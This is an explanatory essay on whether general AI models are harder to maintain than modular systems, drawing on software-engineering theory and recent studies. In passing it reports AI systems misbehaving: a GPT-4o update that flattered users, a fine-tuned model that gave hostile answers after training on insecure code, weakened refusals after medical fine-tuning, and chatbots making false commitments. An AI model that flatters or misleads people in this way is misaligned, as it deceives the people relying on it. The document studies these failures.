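# Monolithic and modular AI systems: is one general model harder to maintain than many specialised parts?

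## The argument and the terms it needs

Most well-known AI products are built on a general model, a single trained neural network meant to handle many unrelated tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. The alternative is a system of specialised parts that its owners can repair or replace individually. Software engineers have long debated a similar choice in ordinary programs. Some of them, along with some AI researchers, expect general models to be brittle and costly to maintain, as large undivided programs have been. Others argue that training one model on everything produces abilities that separate parts would lack.

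A developer that makes its general model better at programming must then check whether the model's medical answers, tone and refusals of dangerous requests have also changed, because the same learned numbers produce all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 illustrates the work involved. Opus 5 replaced Claude Opus 4.8, and its largest gains were in coding, computer use and long stretches of office work. Yet much of the card's more than 190 pages covers other things, including healthcare answers, conversations about suicide and eating disorders, political even-handedness and honesty. Most results held steady or improved. But in some conversations about reducing the harm of risky behaviour, replies had become longer and more detailed than the company wanted. The model also made up factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, although it was more accurate overall.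 Because Opus 5 was a broad upgrade, these results don't show whether the coding work caused either change.

### How a language model is made and changed

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which is set during training rather than written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, describes the usual stages of development. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous and varied collection of text, and often images and sound, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant.

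The developer then trains the model further in two cheaper ways. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of data, such as example answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The developer alternates between training and testing until the results are good enough, then connects the model to a chat window and other software and releases it.

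OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. For each update, staff often tested many small training adjustments separately, then combined them into a single new model and evaluated it. In the update of 25 April 2025, each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own. Together, on OpenAI's early assessment, they may have led the model to flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its tests before launch had covered mathematics, coding and safety, among other things, but none of them tracked flattery.

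New training can also erase old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers guard against it by mixing older data with the new, or by returning to an earlier stage of training and retraining on all the data.

### Modules, interfaces and coupling

The vocabulary for this problem comes from ordinary software. An online shop's payment program might accept an amount and a card number and return either "paid" or "refused". That agreement about inputs, outputs and behaviour is an interface. While it holds, the shop can change its payment program without touching the program that counts stock, which makes each program a module. But if a programmer lets the stock program read the payment program's private records, the stock count will break the next time someone rearranges those records. The two programs are then coupled. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one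 part forces or causes changes in others.

A modular system has parts that interact only through limited, known interfaces, so that someone can change or replace one part without changing the others. In a monolithic system, the functions share so much internal structure that nobody can change one without risk to the others. Many systems fall between the two. Maintenance means all work on a system after its first release: repairing faults, updating, and adding or removing functions. A regression occurs when an updated system fails at something the earlier version did correctly.

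Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security, uses these ideas in *Does current AI represent a dead end?* to argue against large neural networks. Engineers can develop and check a good module by itself, and other people can reuse it while knowing only its interface. A neural network, in Boiten's account, has no internal structure that relates meaningfully to its functions. Testers can therefore test only the whole network, over a range of inputs far too large to cover, and retraining it to repair one fault also affects other behaviour. Boiten also claims that regression testing is impossible, which is too strong, since developers can and do run old tests on new models. But they lack a good reason to believe that behaviour outside the tests is unchanged, and the flattery that OpenAI failed to catch is a fair example of this difficulty.

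### Weights, training process and product

A system can be monolithic at one level and modular at another, so it helps to ask about each level separately.

A model's weights are modular if someone can change or remove one ability by altering a known portion of them, without changing the other abilities.

For the training process, the test is whether a team can train for one ability without repeating or disturbing the training for the rest. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) points out that joint training repeats more work as abilities are added. Suppose a team adds *n* subjects one after another, each with the same amount of data. If it retrains on all the data so far at each step, it processes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 portions of data. If it trains each subject separately, it processes *n* portions, plus a little for joining the results.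 For ten subjects, that is 55 portions compared with roughly 10.

An AI product is modular if a developer can replace one component without rebuilding the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT‑5, a model, from ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Engineers call such a product a compound AI system.

Four examples differ in how monolithic they are at these levels. The simplest is a dense model used alone, which applies all its weights to every piece of text and is monolithic at every level.

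A mixture of experts is harder to place. In such a network, one section of each layer consists of many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and each token (a word or fragment of a word) passes through only a few of them. A small component called the expert router makes the choice. Given the network's internal representation *x* of a token, it assigns every expert *i* a probability *p*ᵢ(*x*), keeps the *k* experts with the highest probabilities, and adds up their outputs *E*ᵢ(*x*) with those probabilities as weightings:

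output(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*) · *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the *k* chosen experts

A mixture of experts saves computation by using only some of its weights for each token. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained an ordinary mixture with 128 experts, 8 of which process each token, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 14 billion weights at a time. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token.

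Wang and colleagues found that the experts in ordinary mixtures specialise in such things as prepositions and punctuation, rather than in subjects like medicine or mathematics, and that a task in any one subject uses most or all of them. When the team kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, scores on subject-knowledge tests fell by about 10 percentage points, and with an eighth they fell by about 15. The usual training method contributes to this because it rewards an even spread of work across experts, which tends to scatter the words of a single document among them. The experts also share the attention layers, which carry information between words, so a change there can affect the whole model. A mixture that the same team trained to keep each document within a limited pool of experts lost only about 1 point when reduced to a quarter of its experts. Training can therefore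 make a mixture more modular, but dividing a model into experts does not make it modular by itself.

A general model that calls a calculator is modular only where the two connect. The model sends the calculator a sum and gets back a number, so the developer can install a better calculator without retraining the model. Everything the model does by itself remains as coupled as before.

The last example is a group of separate models behind a model router, a component outside the models that decides which complete model answers a request. Despite its name, it has little in common with an expert router. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worked partly in this way. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how requests that looked like cybersecurity or biology went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. On one test of long tasks, evaluators found that ordinary science questions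 were also switched mid-task. The router is another part that can fail and needs maintenance.

| System | Weights | Training process | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model used alone | Monolithic | Monolithic | Monolithic |
| Ordinary mixture of experts used alone | Divided into experts, but still monolithic | Monolithic when all experts train together | Monolithic |
| General model that calls a calculator | Monolithic | Monolithic for the model; the calculator needs no training | Modular where the two meet |
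| Separate models behind a model router | Monolithic inside each model, separate between models | Modular if each model's training is independent | Modular |

The condition in the last row matters because of distillation, in which developers train one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The trained model can inherit the other's faults even though the two have separate weights.

### Two meanings of "brittle"

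Critics of monolithic systems call them brittle, which may mean that a small change in the inputs or in the system itself is liable to cause a bad failure, or that one fault is liable to spread to every function. A system can have one of these weaknesses without the other. For example, a calculator that accepts "12.5" but rejects "12,5" fails after a tiny change of input, but the failure stays within arithmetic.

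*Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence*, an essay in favour of specialised AI, illustrates the spreading kind with the Therac‑25, a radiation therapy machine. Earlier models had independent electromechanical switches as a safeguard. The designers removed them and relied on a single software system both to control the beam and to check that it was safe. When the software failed, there was no other safeguard, and patients received massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

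Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that a fault can spread within a model from one task to unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT‑4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original gave none. Fine-tuning on secure code had no similar effect. Because the researchers picked the questions, 20 per cent is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would meet such an answer, but the fault did spread from coding to advice about boredom and marriage.

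### The argument in five steps

The case for modular AI comes in many versions. *Specifications* (2024), by Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, rests it on exact descriptions of what each part should do, and the engineer Eric Drexler has turned it into a forecast. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) adds that specialised systems are easier to audit and secure. The core of the argument is this:

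1. Useful AI systems must change continually.
2. The cost and risk of a change grow with coupling.
3. A general model's abilities are tightly coupled.
4. Specialised parts can match a general model's performance.
5. So modular systems will be easier to maintain, and will tend to win.

Step 5 contains two conclusions. The one about maintenance depends only on steps 1 to 3. The one about winning also depends on step 4 and on the usually unstated assumption that the people who choose AI systems care enough about maintenance for it to decide their choice.

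Few people dispute that useful systems must change (premise 1). The main reply is that developers can often update a system without editing the existing weights, either by supplying new facts from an outside database or by replacing the whole model with a better one. Records of deployed systems are relevant because they show how often and why companies alter released models.

The link between coupling and cost (premise 2) comes from ordinary software, as does most of the evidence for it: theory about how changes spread, statistical studies of large programs, and histories of companies that split up a program or recombined one. The reply is that every division creates an interface that somebody must maintain, so a system can have too many parts as well as too few. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) accept both points in *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems*. They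 write that small components keep changes isolated, but that traffic between components adds overhead and can make the whole system harder to understand.

Researchers test how tightly a general model's abilities are coupled (premise 3) by changing one ability and measuring the rest. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on harmless medical questions substantially weakened a Llama model's refusals of harmful requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning was associated with better safety in one family of models and worse safety in three others. When Morrison and colleagues trained a model for code, its chat score fell from 48.9 to 41.0 and its safety score rose from 51.3 to 75.3, but their training data also included general instructions, so these changes cannot all be attributed to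 code. The main reply to premise 3 is that coupling depends on how developers train a model and can help as well as harm, because the sharing that spreads damage also lets learning on one task improve another.

The forecast probably depends most on premise 4. The relevant evidence comes from comparisons of general and specialised models on the same tasks, attempts to train abilities separately and combine them, and experiments with tools and with several agents. The reply to the premise is that general methods which exploit computing power have tended to beat hand-designed specialisation, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton named the "Bitter Lesson". Even *The Case for Artificial Manifold Intelligence*, an essay in favour of swappable specialists, treats this as the strongest theoretical objection. The margin can be small, however. Averaged over seven kinds of ability, Morrison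 and colleagues scored 49.1 with separately trained experts and 50.5 by retraining one model more fully on everything. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) describes a very small modular model that handled code and ordinary prose together better than a single network did, but notes that such a result is not guaranteed against a model retrained on all the data.

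The main objection to the conclusion (5) is that general models keep absorbing the functions of the parts around them, and buyers may prefer better performance to easier upkeep. Lu and colleagues expected this absorption. They sketched two systems that might exist in ten years: a chain of several models and a single very large one. They judged that the chain might be easier to maintain and the single model might perform better, but declined to say which was the better choice without experiments. Comparing past forecasts with what companies later built gives the most direct evidence of which kind of system tends to win, and records of deployed systems help show whether maintenance was a reason.

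## Theory: why separate parts should be cheaper to change

The theory that coupling makes a system hard to change is older than large neural networks. It comes from work on complex systems, programming and the economics of design, and it depends on conditions that an AI system may not meet.

### Simon's watchmakers

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Their watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger sub-assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the telephone, he loses only the sub-assembly he is working on.

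Let *p* be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds a part, and let *E*(*n*) be the average number of parts he places, including wasted ones, before he has placed *n* in a row. To get *n* in a row he must first get *n* − 1 and then place one more. With probability *p* that last placement fails and he starts again:

*E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + *p* · *E*(*n*)

Since *E*(0) = 0, the solution is

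*E*(*n*) = ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p*

Simon set *p*, the chance of an interruption each time a part is added, at 1 per cent. Tempus must place 1,000 parts in a row without interruption, so he places about 2.3 million parts per finished watch on average. Hora needs about 10.6 placements for each sub-assembly, and a watch takes 111 of them (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,174 placements in total. Tempus does about 2,000 times as much work per watch as Hora.

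Simon's own figure was "about four thousand times". He reasoned that Tempus needs 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly and loses 20 times as many parts at each interruption (100 against 5), while Hora must complete 111 assemblies for each of Tempus's. That gives 20,000 × 20 / 111, or about 3,600, which he rounded up. The figure of 5 parts is about right for an interrupted attempt, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts, so the average attempt takes about 9.6 placements. Using 9.6 instead of 5 roughly halves the answer. This doesn't affect Simon's point, and he warned readers not to take the number seriously.

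The result is much more sensitive to the rate of interruptions:

| Chance of interruption per part | Parts Tempus places | Parts Hora places | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | about 2,000 |

Without interruptions, Hora is the slower of the two, because joining sub-assemblies is extra work. They are equally fast at about one interruption per 5,000 parts. So even in the parable most often used to defend modular design, it saves time only if interruptions undo work often enough.

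The watchmakers are building watches rather than maintaining them. In maintenance, the closest equivalent to a telephone call is a failed change that sends a team back to its last working version. Another of Simon's examples, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, is closer to testing. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. The clicks correspond to tests of individual parts. Boiten complains that testers can examine a neural network only as a whole, which would make it like the safe without clicks. This comparison is wrong for training, because the algorithm computes a correction for every weight, but it better describes an engineer trying to find the cause of one wrong answer.

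### Nearly separate systems

Simon's more general idea was near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, parts affect one another strongly within a group and weakly between groups. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures even out within each room in hours and across the building in days.

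Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* for each degree of temperature difference. If we arrange these rates in a table, with cubicles from the same room next to one another, all the large rates lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and every rate outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in aggregate, through something like their average temperatures.

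An engineer can change one part of a weakly coupled system and ignore most of the detail in the others. But the parts still affect each other, and the effects take time to appear, so a test run immediately after a change could miss them.

Simon called near-decomposability "a rather strong property" and noted that only a tiny fraction of imaginable systems have it, but he thought it was common in nature and society. Measurement is needed to determine whether a given neural network has it and how tightly coupled the parts of a real program are.

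### Parnas and information hiding

A programmer still has to decide where to divide a program into modules. David Parnas (1972) addressed this problem in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, using a small program that makes an index as his example. The program reads lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. "Cheap watches break" also yields "watches break cheap" and "break cheap watches", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

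Parnas thought most programmers would give each step of the process its own module (input, shifting, alphabetising and output) and add a fifth to run them in order. These modules share tables in memory, so each depends on how the tables are laid out. His alternative added a module that stores the lines. The other modules can access the lines only through a few functions, such as one that returns a given character of a given word. He then listed five decisions that were likely to change.

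| Decision that changes | Modules affected if divided by steps | Modules affected in Parnas's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Making an index of the shifted lines instead of storing them in full | Shifting, alphabetising, output | Shifting |
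| Alphabetising everything once, in advance | Alphabetising and output, at least | Alphabetising |

If each decision changes once, the division by steps requires at least 16 module changes and the alternative requires 5. Parnas called his principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the rest, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works.

Parnas's example is thin evidence. A good programmer could write the whole index program in a week or two, and Parnas reasoned about the changes instead of timing anyone who made them. He also chose which changes to consider, and information hiding protects against the changes that a designer foresees. If users had asked for a page number beside each entry, for example, the line-storage interface would have needed a new function, and several modules would have changed under either division.

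Parnas also warned that his alternative could run slowly because its modules call one another constantly. To avoid this, he proposed a tool that would merge the modules' code while assembling the program, so the boundaries might no longer be visible in the finished product. He accepted this because people study and change a program in forms other than the one that runs.

Parnas needed boundaries between modules in the version of a program that people edit, but not in the running program. This weakens the objection that nobody can see any modules in a neural network's weights. But the version people edit for a jointly trained network is its training data and code, and a single example in the data can influence any of the weights.

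### Modules as options

Hiding a decision leaves a team free to change it later. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002), a paper drawn from their book *Design Rules* (2000), values this freedom by treating a module as an option. A team can try a new design and keep the old one if the new one is worse.

The core of the argument takes a few lines. Suppose a redesign changes the value of a whole system by an amount *X*, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The team adopts the redesign only if *X* is positive, so the attempt is worth on average

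E[max(*X*, 0)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

Now split the design into *j* modules that vary independently and equally, and whose values add up to the same total. Variances of independent quantities add, so each module has variance σ²/*j* and standard deviation σ/√*j*. The team accepts or rejects each new module by itself, and the *j* options together are worth

*j* × (σ/√*j*) / √(2π) = √*j* × σ / √(2π)

Splitting the design into *j* modules multiplies the option value by √*j*. With σ = 100 and *j* = 4, a redesign of the whole is worth about 40. Each module has a standard deviation of 50 and is worth about 20, so the four together are worth about 80, twice as much. The gain arises when results are mixed, because a team with three good modules and one bad one can keep the three, whereas with an undivided design it would have to accept or reject all four together.

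This leaves out costs. Clark and Baldwin subtract the cost of creating the modular architecture, and also account for the cost of experimenting on each module and the module's "visibility", roughly how much other modules depend on it. Even a rough allowance for costs limits how many modules are worth having. If each module in the example costs 5 to keep separate, the net value is about 40√*j* − 5*j*, which peaks at 16 modules and falls to about zero at 64.

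The modules must also vary independently. *The Valuation of Modular Projects* (Rodrigues and Armada, 2005) presents a more general model that allows for correlation. In the simple version here, if every pair of modules has correlation ρ and the total variance stays the same, the multiplier becomes √(*j* / (1 + (*j* − 1)ρ)). For four modules with a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 2 to about 1.26. Specialised AI models fine-tuned from the same base model probably share many of its strengths and faults, which would make them correlated.

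The theory also requires that the values of separate changes add up. OpenAI's GPT‑4o update, which made the model flatter users, casts doubt on whether adjustments to shared weights meet this condition. Because OpenAI had merged its adjustments into one model, it could only keep or withdraw them all.

Finally, someone must be able to tell which design is better. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, think that people can rank virtually all designs by their outcomes, at least among designs with the same function. That seems right for the speed of a chip, but it is less clear that people can rank chatbots by tact.

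Besides option value, *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists making complexity manageable and letting teams work in parallel as benefits of modules. A design whose parts have little option value could therefore still be worth dividing.

### Dividing the task and fixing the interfaces

All of these arguments assume that somebody has already divided the task. In economics, Simon had to treat consumption as an exception to near-decomposability, because most industries depend heavily on only a few others but consumers buy from nearly all of them. Language may be a similar exception in AI. A medical module and a legal module both need to understand ordinary sentences. Either each has its own copy of that ability, and somebody must train and maintain both, or they share one copy and become coupled through it.

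Interfaces are also hard to settle in advance. Parnas made what he called "a design error" in a tiny program he wrote to demonstrate good interfaces. He specified that the shifting module would supply the shifted lines in a particular order, though no other module needed that order. This ruled out a version of the program that generated the lines in alphabetical order from the start and so needed no separate sorting step.

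Learned components add a difficulty of their own because a trained model checks neither its input nor its output (Kriens and Verbelen, 2019, *What Machine Learning can learn from Software Modularity*). If engineers train an image classifier on pictures whose pixel values average zero, and another component sends it values between zero and one, the classifier will still return a label, probably the wrong one, and nothing will report a fault. The interface therefore includes facts about the training data that don't appear in the code.

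Kriens and Verbelen propose that every model carry a machine-readable declaration of what it accepts and provides, so that software can block connections between incompatible parts. Their sample declaration, for a model that reads handwritten digits, gives the height and width of the image, the kind of output and the training dataset. It doesn't give the scale of the pixel values, so it wouldn't catch the mismatch they describe unless somebody inferred the scale from the dataset's name. A fuller declaration could fix this omission, but the general problem of knowing which facts to declare would remain.

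### Specifying behaviour in ordinary language

Pixel values are at least numbers. Much of what people ask of a language model has no exact description at all, and Stoica and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to building dependable systems from such models. They distinguish two kinds of description. A statement specification sets out what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification sets out how to check the result. For a radio these would be the circuit diagram and the voltages and currents to expect at various points in the circuit. For the task "solve *x*³ − *x* = 0" the equation serves as both, because anyone can substitute an answer back into it. (Even here the check is incomplete: substitution confirms that 1 is a solution without revealing that 0 and −1 are missing.)

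Requests in ordinary language often leave out facts the system needs. In one example, a user wants to know how long it takes to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but doesn't mention the states or the means of transport. The system replies with the flight time from Italy to France. Dividing the system into specialists would not have supplied the missing facts. The system could have asked what the user meant or stated its assumptions, and a single model can do either as well as a group of specialists can.

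Vagueness affects the two designs differently. The developer of a monolithic system may be unable to say whether a changed answer is a regression, because nobody settled what the right answer was. The developer of a modular system has the same problem, both with the system's final answers and at each internal boundary where one part passes ordinary text to another. Ten parts that all exchange text with one another have 45 such boundaries. However, an engineer can inspect the text passed at each boundary to find where an error began. Stoica and colleagues list the difficulty of doing this inside a single large model as one of that design's main weaknesses.

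Developers can already force a model's output into a fixed format, but this mostly constrains its form, not its meaning. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund, which the airline later had to honour. A format check would not have caught the mistake, because "Refund allowed: yes" is correctly formatted even when it is false. Narrow rules can do better if someone thinks of them in advance. For example, a minimum price would have stopped a Chevrolet chatbot from agreeing to sell a recent model for $1.

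*Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) proposes putting rules of this kind in "symbolic seams" at the boundaries between components. A seam takes in data of a declared type and the current, numbered version of a set of rules. It passes on data of a declared type, reports whether the checks succeeded, and records the rule version and evidence used. If a component's output varies from run to run, the declaration can include statistical properties, such as how closely the component's stated confidence should match its accuracy.

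Schuler and colleagues' main example is a company assistant that starts office procedures under changing policies. If the company adds an approval rule, its engineers issue a new version of the rules at the relevant seam, rerun the tests there and restore the old version if something goes wrong. Schuler and colleagues compare this with retraining a model that has learned the policy, and with editing a policy scattered across prompts. They say the prompt-based approach splits a task's execution into steps but leaves the rules between them informal, which seems a fair criticism of many systems built from several prompts.

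A seam would catch more errors when more of the task can be expressed as types. Suppose the assistant reads a receipt and produces a claim for €900 under "travel". A seam can check that the amount is a number, that "travel" is a permitted category and that a manager has approved any claim above €500. It can't check that the receipt was for travel. Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that a seam makes the declared interface checkable but does not guarantee all the reasoning that follows. They offer the idea as a proposal and a research agenda, without experiments. The idea is also not an argument for specialised models in particular, since engineers could place the same seam between a general model and the company's payment system.

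### What theory shows about interference

Having to learn very different things might also directly harm a single model's performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* gives the most explicit mathematical treatment of this idea. Its modular design combines expert models, each trained on one domain and then frozen, with a gate that sets the weight of each expert's prediction for a given text.

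The analysis measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*(*P* ‖ *M*). This is zero when a model *M* gives every text the same probability as the true distribution *P*, and it grows as the two differ. Let *P*ₖ be the distribution of texts in domain *k*, let λₖ be that domain's share of the data, and let *P* be the resulting mixture. Then for any model *M*,

Σ λₖ *D*(*P*ₖ ‖ *M*) = *D*(*P* ‖ *M*) + *J*

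The left side is the model's average error on the separate domains. The right side is its error on the mixture plus *J*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different the domains are and which the researchers call interference. For two equally common domains that share no texts, *J* is log 2, or about 0.69. A model that matches the mixture perfectly still has an average error of 0.69 on the separate domains, because it gets no indication of a text's domain before the text begins.

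From this the researchers conclude that a single model's error cannot fall below *J*, whereas a gated model's error can be as low as that of its worst expert, so the gated model is guaranteed to have lower error whenever its worst expert's error is smaller than *J*. This does not follow, because the limit *J* applies to average error on the separate domains, while the gated model's guarantee applies to error on the mixture. The equation holds for every model, including gated ones, and the proof of the gated model's guarantee relies on this. When both designs are measured the same way, *J* is the same for both and cancels out.

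The formal theorem about joint training is weaker. It gives a lower bound on the error of the best jointly trained model on the mixture, equal to the specialists' average error minus *J*. As the domains grow more different, *J* rises and the bound falls. If the specialists' errors are 0.1 and *J* is 0.69, the bound is −0.59, which is uninformative because error is never negative.

The result about the gate is sounder. The researchers prove that there is a single gate whose error is bounded on every mixture of the domains. If two domains don't overlap and each expert has an error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 on an even mixture and rises to about 0.79 when all the text comes from one domain. But the gate in the proof has to read a whole text before it sets the weights, so a model using it cannot generate text word by word. For practical use, the researchers trained a small router to imitate the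 gate.

They also identify conditions in which joint training does as well or better. It does exactly as well for what they call linear models. A simple case is a table of word frequencies, where averaging a medical table and a legal table, weighted by the amount of text behind each, gives the same table as counting all the text together. Joint training can do better when the combined data contain patterns that no separate domain has. For example, suppose one expert is trained on cats and another on dogs, and neither is trained on articles that compare the two animals. A single model trained on everything, including the comparisons, can learn how such articles are written, while the gate can only blend the two experts. Many of the tasks people give a general model probably combine domains in this way.

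In an experiment with artificial data, the researchers used two contradictory rules for continuing a sequence of numbers, adding one or subtracting one. The gated model beat single networks trained on an even mixture of the two, including one with more weights than the gated model. When each rule supplied between 30 and 70 per cent of the test data, it also beat networks trained on data with the same proportions as the test. Those networks did better when nearly all the data followed one rule. In principle, a single network could identify the rule from the first two numbers and continue the sequence perfectly, so its poor result probably reflects limited capacity or a difficulty in training, because the two rules require opposite changes to the same weights.

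With real text, the researchers combined three experts of about 1.6 billion weights each, trained on Wikipedia, code and educational web pages. The combination had an average error per token of 4.73, compared with 4.83 for a single network of 4.9 billion weights. Both errors are high for models of this size. In their smaller experiment, a single network with about 20 million weights had an error of 5.13, so a network roughly 250 times as large reduced the error by only 0.30. The large models were probably far from fully trained, and longer training could change the comparison in either direction.

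## Statistical studies of coupling and maintenance in software

Researchers can use ordinary programs to test premise 2, that the cost and risk of a change grow with coupling, because companies keep old versions of their code and records of who changed what. They have used such records since the 1970s, though few had cost figures.

### OS/360 and the laws of software evolution

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, studied OS/360, an IBM operating system that had gone through more than twenty releases. For 21 of them they knew how many modules the system contained and how many of those modules programmers had worked on since the previous release. (IBM's "modules" were simply its units of code, and many were probably too entangled to count as modules in the stricter sense.) The share of modules handled rose roughly as

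share = 0.14 + 0.0012*R*²

where *R* is the number of the release in the sequence. This gives 14 per cent at the start and 67 per cent by release 21, although the earlier releases scatter widely around the curve.

Belady and Lehman proposed three laws based on these data and general experience. A program that people use keeps changing until it is cheaper to replace it. Its structure decays unless somebody works to prevent this. Its growth is erratic from one release to the next but follows a smooth trend in the long run. The first law is premise 1 of the argument for modular AI, and the second is relevant to premise 2. In a later chapter, *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, they attributed the decay to how programmers judge changes. Altering a few lines nearly always looks cheaper than rebuilding, and for any single change it usually is, but a long series of unconnected changes gradually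 ruins the design.

The rising share is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Programmers handled about 11 modules a day throughout the system's life, while the system grew, on the fitted trend, from about 960 modules to nearly 5,000. At that rate, the first release on the curve represents about 12 days of work and the last about ten months. A ten-month job will touch more of a program than a 12-day job, however well the program is designed. Belady and Lehman called their measure "clearly inadequate", partly because it doesn't separate the organisation of the system from the nature of the work. The number of files that programmers change for each request would be a better measure. *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2007) reports, in its review of earlier work, that Eick and colleagues counted this in 1999 and found that it rose as code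 aged.

Large changes to OS/360 also appear to have been risky. Three releases added more than about 400 modules each. IBM had to follow the first with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two ran late and performed disappointingly, and after the last one IBM made an unplanned split of the operating system into at least two. Three cases can't establish a threshold, but they fit the idea that a team can absorb only so much change at once.

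Shape of Code's *Lehman 'laws' of software evolution* (2019) is scathing about the laws. It counts only 19 data points in the original dataset, and argues that the laws can't be used to make predictions and have survived because they are too vague to refute. Belady and Lehman did report successful forecasts for OS/360 itself, but the complaint about vagueness is fair, especially for the second law, because a defender can explain any improvement in a program's structure by saying that somebody must have worked on it. MacCormack and colleagues say that later attempts to verify the laws had mixed results, and suggest that differences in modularity may be one reason.

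### Measuring how far a change can travel

Later researchers measured coupling from the code. A design structure matrix is a square table with one row and one column for each file. A mark in row *x*, column *y* means that file *x* depends on file *y*, usually because it calls a function there. If *x* depends on *y* and *y* depends on *z*, then a change to *z* might also affect *x*, so the researchers add marks for indirect dependencies until there are no more to add. Propagation cost is the share of cells that then contain a mark:

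propagation cost = marked cells / *n*², for a program of *n* files

Suppose a program has six files in a chain, each calling the next. Counting itself, the first file depends on six files, the second on five, and so on. That makes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 of 36 possible dependencies, a propagation cost of 58 per cent. If the files form two separate chains of three, each chain has 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 dependencies, and the propagation cost falls to 12/36, or 33 per cent.

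Adding one or two dependencies can greatly raise the propagation cost. If a programmer makes the last file in the chain of six call the first, every file depends on every other and the propagation cost rises to 100 per cent. *Technical Debt in Large Systems* (Sturtevant, 2013) gives an example with 12 files, in which two people each add a link that breaks the design rules. The number of direct dependencies marked in the table rises only from 47 to 49, but when indirect dependencies are included, the number of marks rises from 81 to 144, filling every cell. A programmer looking at either new link alone would see little wrong with it.

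Propagation cost counts an indirect path through ten files the same as a direct call, and it includes every path along which a change could spread, whether or not changes do spread that way. Parnas's information hiding is meant to stop changes from spreading along these paths, so a program with carefully maintained interfaces could have a high propagation cost and still be easy to change.

### Linux and Mozilla

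MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used these matrices to compare the Linux operating system, which open-source developers had built, with Mozilla, a web browser that began as a proprietary product. The first version of Mozilla was significantly less modular than Linux. Its developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and the new version was more modular than both the first and Linux.

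An operating system and a browser do different jobs, so the initial gap might have come from the programs' purposes rather than from how people organised the work. The redesign is more informative because it shows that a browser didn't have to be as tightly coupled as the first Mozilla was. It is also the closest this literature comes to an experiment, since developers deliberately changed the coupling of one product. However, the comparison covers only the programs' structure and does not establish whether Mozilla became easier to maintain. The researchers called their results exploratory.

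### Which files survive and which need attention

A 2007 study by MacCormack and colleagues came closer to measuring maintenance. They obtained the source code for six major releases of a successful commercial product, dating from the early 1990s to 2006, during which it grew from 156 files to 2,756. They classed a file as core if it depended on many others, directly or indirectly, and many others depended on it, and as peripheral if it had few dependencies in either direction. They then examined which files survived into the next release, and which surviving files acquired "surprise" dependencies, meaning new links to other old files that were unrelated to files being added or removed.

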